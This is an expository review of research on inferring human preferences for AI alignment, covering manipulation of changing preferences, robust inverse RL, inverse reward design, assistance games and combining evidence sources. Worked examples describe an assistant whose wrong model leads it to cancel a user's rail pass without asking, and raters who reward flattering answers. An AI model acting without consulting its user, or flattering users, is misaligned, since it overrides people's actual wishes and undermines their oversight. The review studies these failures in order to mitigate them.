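The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule. It accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Of the policies that pass, it then excludes any that another improves on for some versions without harming the rest. The objective protects Bob, but it would also forbid a teacher from introducing a reluctant pupil to opera, even if the pupil would come to love it. The numbers in the two cases could be identical, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that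 the formal description of a problem may not contain enough information to determine which influence is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems already reflect this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective like the first. Language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers have one like the second, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

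One could reply that whether influence is acceptable depends on how it works. For example, it is objectionable to lie to Bob but not to show the pupil good performances. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would help if reward functions could evaluate preference changes directly, but their model doesn't allow this. Even then, Bob before and after his conversion might disagree about whether it was legitimate.

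A theorem in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) suggests a partial answer from economics. If preferences adapt in a suitable way, a series of changes that the person welcomes at each step never leads back to where it began. Some stable index then rises along every such series and could serve as a measure of improvement. Derek's preferences don't meet this condition, because he would welcome becoming a poet and then welcome giving it up. Bob's preferences create no such circle, but neither version of him would welcome becoming the other, so no series of welcome changes connects them and the theorem can't show which is better.

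One could also accept the examples but doubt how much they matter, because they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the machine knows all the reward functions and how they change, and that doing nothing is a clearly defined option. They note that people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it, and they are cautiously optimistic that machines could make acceptable compromises too.

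### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these difficulties come from treating preferences as basic. In the paper's view, people construct preferences when they have to decide. They evaluate the options against values such as health or honesty, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then choose. A record of choices shows the result but not the reasons. If Rosa turns down a job because it involves deceiving clients, an observer who learns only that she preferred another job won't know what she would think of a third.

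Weighing two options doesn't always produce an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank the two and still not consider them equal. If they were equal, an extra $100 in one country would be enough to make it the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't be. An ordinary reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or ranked. Reward functions that depend only on the present state and action also can't express a wish to keep a promise, unless the state includes a record of the promise.

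An observer could try to infer what a person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, which works when people are mistaken about facts or still discovering their tastes. It doesn't settle what to do when someone's values change but they haven't become better informed, or when they have adapted to oppression.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone it affects should help decide those norms. A good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what its users want, help them think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, leave room for their values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that current training already partly works this way, because people who rate a chatbot's answers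 usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless rather than report what they personally want. They accept that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually weigh cost against quality or comfort.

Under this proposal, a good assistant still has to find out what its user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can still make every mistake about choice sets, beliefs and biases described earlier. It also has to learn the norms from people's judgements, which are also behaviour and so raise the same inference problem. If raters prefer answers that flatter them, for example, somebody must decide whether flattery is part of good assistance or a bias in the ratings.

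Preferences can also be represented by richer reward functions, which can depend on whole histories or give separate scores to separate values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend some of these extensions, but point out that unrestricted utility functions over histories are even harder to identify from behaviour.

Norms can adapt to circumstances too. If nearly everyone at Rosa's firm has come to believe that women don't want promotion, they may agree that a good assistant would never mention the vacancy to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, and want AI systems to help people reason about which ones to keep. An assistant that told Rosa about the vacancy and her real chances would let her decide. It wouldn't first need to work out whether she no longer wanted the job or just didn't expect to get it.

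## What can be done when the model is bound to be wrong?

Telling Rosa about the vacancy is one way to help someone without first inferring their preferences correctly. Several other methods try to limit the harm from a wrong model instead of waiting for a correct one. Each replaces some of the usual assumptions with weaker ones, so it helps with some errors but not others.

### Tolerating slightly wrong dynamics

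Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that watches a person in one environment and then has to act in another. The learner knows its own transition function, T_L, but not the person's, T_E. It uses maximum causal entropy to find a policy that spends as much time in each state as the person did. The mismatch between the environments is

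d = max Σ |T_L(s′ | s, a) − T_E(s′ | s, a)|,

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum is over all states and actions, so d lies between 0 and 2. If rewards depend only on the state and never exceed R_max in size, the mismatch costs the learner at most γ R_max d / (1 − γ)².

Suppose a person can go to a warm room, worth 1 a step for ever, or a cold one, worth −1 a step. The floor is slippery, so when they head for the warm room they end up in the cold one 10% of the time. The learner's floor is dry, so to match the record it has to go to the cold room on purpose 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this reduces its total reward from 9 to 7.2. The bound allows a loss of 18, which is the difference between always choosing the warm room and always choosing the cold one, so it guarantees nothing here. The loss is still proportional to the mismatch, as the bound suggests.

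The robust version of the algorithm adds an imaginary opponent, who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The combined behaviour of the learner and the opponent has to match the record. With α = 0.9, the opponent's moves account for all the recorded visits to the cold room, so the learner always chooses the warm one and loses nothing.

Viano and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds where the person's moves went wrong up to 20% of the time and the learner's up to 10%. As the person's environment became noisier than the learner's, the standard algorithm did steadily worse, while the robust one stayed closer to the best possible result. When the person's environment had little noise, the robust algorithm was sometimes slightly worse because it corrected for an error that wasn't there. The main comparison used whichever of four opponent strengths did best.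 An observer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way, but could choose a sensible value from a rough estimate of the person's dynamics.

The bound covers only how well the learner does in its own environment. Skalse and Abate's theorems still apply, so a reward that works in that environment may fail in others.

The method also handles slips better than missing options. If the observer thinks that the train takes the commuter to work, but it actually leaves them at a closed station, d is 2. To allow for an error that large, α would have to be 0, and the opponent would make every move.

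### Noticing that no explanation fits

Suppose someone keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's list of features leaves out height above the table, the robot will try to explain the pushes with other features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate β along with the reward. It treats a low β as a sign that the robot's hypotheses can't explain what the person is doing, whereas a low β would normally mean that the person is careless.

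A low β also limits the damage from a wrong model. Suppose a push is e^β times as likely under one hypothesis as under another. The push then favours the first hypothesis by 20 to 1 if β = 3, but by only 1.1 to 1 if β = 0.1. The robot therefore learns little from pushes it can't explain, and could ask about them instead. Bobu and colleagues tried the method with demonstrations and corrections on a robot arm and call the results promising, but the tasks involved only movement planning with a few possible features.

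A good fit doesn't prove that the model is right. If the observer assumes that the person with the bad knee values scenery at either +1 or −1, then +1 with β = 1.5 fits their walks by the river perfectly. The error appears only when the observer also sees walks where the scenic path is the steep one. Over equal numbers of both kinds of walk, the person chooses the scenic path half the time, and the estimate of β falls to 0.

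Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to be worse for more expressive models, which can explain almost any single input. They think the robot would need much more input, and more varied input, before every explanation failed.

The method would not help with the worker and the locked thermostat. Someone who "chooses" the cold room every day looks extremely consistent, so the estimate of β goes up. A low β can reveal a missing feature when the person's choices seem erratic, but when the person had no choice, the false explanation fits the behaviour very well.

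### Relying on what all the answers share

If several reward functions fit the behaviour, the observer can keep them all and use only the conclusions they share. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, identify these conclusions for the causal entropy model. Shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so any reward function that fits gives the right difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

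Even the logarithmic reward gives the right difference in value between going to the café and going to the park, which is 0.9. Under the true reward, always going to the café is worth 3.6 and always going to the park is worth 2.7. Under the logarithmic reward, setting off for the café is worth −0.56. Setting off for the park is worth −0.84, and picking one of the two equally likely paths adds 0.9 × log ½ = −0.62, for a total of −1.46.

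The shared conclusions also include what the person would do if they lost an option. If one of the park's paths closes, the true reward and the logarithmic reward both imply that trips to the café will rise from 57% of Saturdays to 71%. The shared conclusions don't include what the person would do if the dynamics changed, as when the café cut its hours. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) found something similar in economics, where predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend on unproven assumptions about rewards, but important classes of prediction don't.

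Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for these comparisons, which flexible IRL methods usually don't provide. The intervals allow for errors in estimating the policy and the dynamics, but not for a wrong behavioural model. If the person has a bias that the model leaves out, the true reward may not be in the set. Allowing for every possible planner would guarantee that the set includes the true reward, but the rewards in it might then have nothing useful in common, as with the five explanations of the smoker.

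*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates what an observer can still predict without knowing an agent's model of the world. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the original population, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure, and B works for all of these patients while A works for half. The AI then moves to patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

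The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to the treatments if their blood pressure were healthy, so the AI might believe anything about them. It may expect B to work for 40–100% of the new patients and A for 20–80%. The advantage it expects from B could therefore be anything from −40 to 80 percentage points, and the observer can't rule out either choice. If 80% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates, the ranges would have been 80–100% for B and 40–60% for A, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B.

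The bounds widen as the assumptions weaken. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision. Their observer also sees how well each treatment worked, which gives direct information about utility. An observer who had to infer a person's rewards as well could usually rule out less.

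### Treating a stated goal as evidence

An observer might avoid some of these problems by asking people to write down the reward function they want a machine to follow. But people make mistakes when they do this, because they usually have particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. Their model is

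P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training environment),

where the expectation is for a robot that follows the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then runs IRL as if somebody had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

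In the main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training environment contains none. A robot that takes the written reward literally will later drive through lava if that is the shortest way. Under inverse reward design, the robot infers that the designer would have written the same reward whether they hated lava or didn't mind it, so it remains uncertain about which is true.

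This uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing the lava saves 4 steps, each worth 1, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. Crossing is worth 4 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward will still cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to the bad possibilities, and their robot goes round the lava.

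The robot also avoided squares where two sensors disagreed after always agreeing in training. In harder tests, it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the method did much better than following the written reward literally.

The method fails if the robot is wrong about which situations the designer considered. If it assumes the designer tested the reward on a map with lava, it will infer from the missing penalty that the designer is indifferent to lava. Caution also makes the robot less useful, because it would avoid an unfamiliar bridge for the same reason it avoids lava.

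### Staying uncertain enough to ask

Researchers call the two-player version of Russell's proposal an assistance game. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that uncertainty about the reward gives the robot an incentive to seek supervision.

Suppose an assistant is thinking of cancelling the commuter's rail pass. Cancelling is worth 2 if the commuter prefers the bus and −10 if they prefer the train. At even odds, cancelling without asking is worth −4 on average, while asking first, and cancelling only if the commuter says they prefer the bus, is worth 1.

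One objection is that the robot's uncertainty comes from its model, so a wrong model can remove that uncertainty. After the commuter takes three bus trips, an assistant whose model omits the train closure assigns a 99.8% probability to the commuter preferring the bus. Asking is then worth only 0.025 more than cancelling at once. If an interruption carries a penalty of 0.05, the assistant will cancel the pass without asking.

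Hadfield-Menell similarly proves that if a robot follows a person's orders but its preference model omits something they care about, it will always have a positive probability of making wrong choices. More generally, when goals compete for the same resources, optimising any fixed and incomplete list of them can cause arbitrarily large losses.

Designers can give the assistant a broader model. The observer who gave a 10% chance to a train closure was only 78% sure after ten bus trips. An assistant with that model asks, because asking is worth 2.2 more than cancelling at once. But this helps only if somebody thought of closures in advance. Hadfield-Menell proposes two remedies that don't require listing every omission. People can keep revising the robot's goals as they see the results, or the robot can limit how much it changes anything outside its task. Neither remedy makes the inferred preferences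 correct, but both give people more opportunity to repair the mistake.

In assistance games, the person may also know that the robot is learning and act partly to teach it. Someone might swing a cup in a wide arc around a laptop to show that the laptop matters. A robot that understands the lesson can learn much faster, but one that takes the demonstration literally may conclude that the person likes wide arcs. In one game that Hadfield-Menell analyses, the person's actions are only a code for telling the robot what the person has found out. The pair can learn as fast as possible if both use the same code, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if they use different ones.

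### Combining different kinds of evidence

Demonstrations are only one source of information about what people want. Jeon and colleagues treat many other sources as choices too, each with its own set of options and a rule connecting those options to what the robot does. For example, they treat switching a robot off as choosing "what it has done so far, then nothing" over "what it was about to do". The table lists the options for several kinds of evidence, along with an assumption for each that could easily be wrong.

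| Evidence | Options the person is taken to have had | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | They could carry out the path they wanted |
| Comparison | The two paths shown | They noticed what mattered in both |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | One push shows how the rest of the movement should change |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or letting it continue | They objected to what it was about to do |
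| Spoken instruction | Everything they might have said | They meant it, and the robot knows which actions fit the words |
| Praise or punishment | One or the other | The robot knows what they expected it to do |

Someone who switches off a noisy robot to answer the phone will seem to dislike the route it was taking.

A second source of evidence helps most when it can settle something the first can't. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a person compares two paths to a goal, one over a rug and one around it. Because both paths reach the goal, the answer shows how the person feels about the rug but not whether they want the robot to reach the goal. A demonstration reveals something about both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can rule out something the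 other can't. But it also finds that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so adding a new kind of evidence may help less than observing the person in a different environment.

Sources can also contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who says they want avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. They may have said it to impress their friends, or they may want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation.

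The usual Bayesian method multiplies the evidence from the two sources. Suppose the observer thinks that the statement favours "prefers toast" by 100 to 1. The person then chooses cake ten times, and the observer assumes β = 1 and a preference of size 2 one way or the other. Each choice of cake favours "prefers cake" by 7.4 to 1, so ten favour it by about 485 million to 1. The combined odds are nearly 5 million to 1 for cake. The choices outweigh the statement because there are ten of them, and they would do so even if every one had been a moment of weakness.

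Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when sources conflict, the observer should consider a broader range of rewards that includes compromises between them. They imagine an assistant booking a flight for someone who says they want the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If an hour is worth $1 to the traveller, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is best. An assistant that considered only the two extremes, in which the traveller cares only about time or only about price, would never offer either of these flights. Considering the broader range gives it a reason to ask before booking.

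The range can't be too broad, or the assistant would never do anything without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want most of the rewards in it to favour whatever both sources support. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards that would produce behaviour between what the two sources support. In a simple test environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well, but every method they tried gave up some of one for the other. If both sources are wrong in the same way, the assistant will become more confident in the error. That could easily happen if the person has also told themselves that they like the cold office.

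### Inferring values from other values

Some preferences may never show up in any of these sources. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that most people have never had a chance to run away from a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can guess that they wouldn't want one there. They care about their health, and a scorpion would threaten it. An observer could infer in the same way that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, a preference that RLSP would miss.

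De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome to a person is its worth for its own sake, plus the changes it makes to the chances of other outcomes, each weighted by how much the person values that outcome. Suppose that flu is worth −10 to Miriam and she thinks a vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. An observer who sees her getting vaccinated can work backwards and infer that she doesn't want flu.

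An ordinary reward function can hide this structure. If the observer infers that Miriam values each vaccination for its own sake at 0.1, an assistant could count a year of daily vaccinations as worth 36.5, far more than avoiding flu. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple environment in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. The method requires the observer to know what the person believes and to assume that the person chooses sensible means to their ends. Without knowing Miriam's beliefs, for example, the observer can't tell whether she refuses the vaccination because she doesn't mind flu or because she thinks that vaccines don't work. The paper also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is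 harmless.

### Which remedy suits which error?

| Error | What can help | What the observer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities slightly wrong | Robust IRL | A rough idea of how wrong they are |
| A missing feature | Estimating β in varied situations, then asking | Situations in which the false explanation fails |
| An option the person never had | Allowing for closures and locks, asking, or inferring from other values | Some reason to suspect it, since the wrong model may fit well |
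| Several rewards fit equally well | Conclusions that they share, or evidence with different ambiguities | A correct behavioural model |
| A written goal that overlooks new situations | Inverse reward design with cautious planning | Knowledge of what the designer had in mind |
| A bias or false belief mistaken for a preference | Comparing choices with statements and corrections, or learning the bias from examples | A normative assumption about which choices are mistakes |
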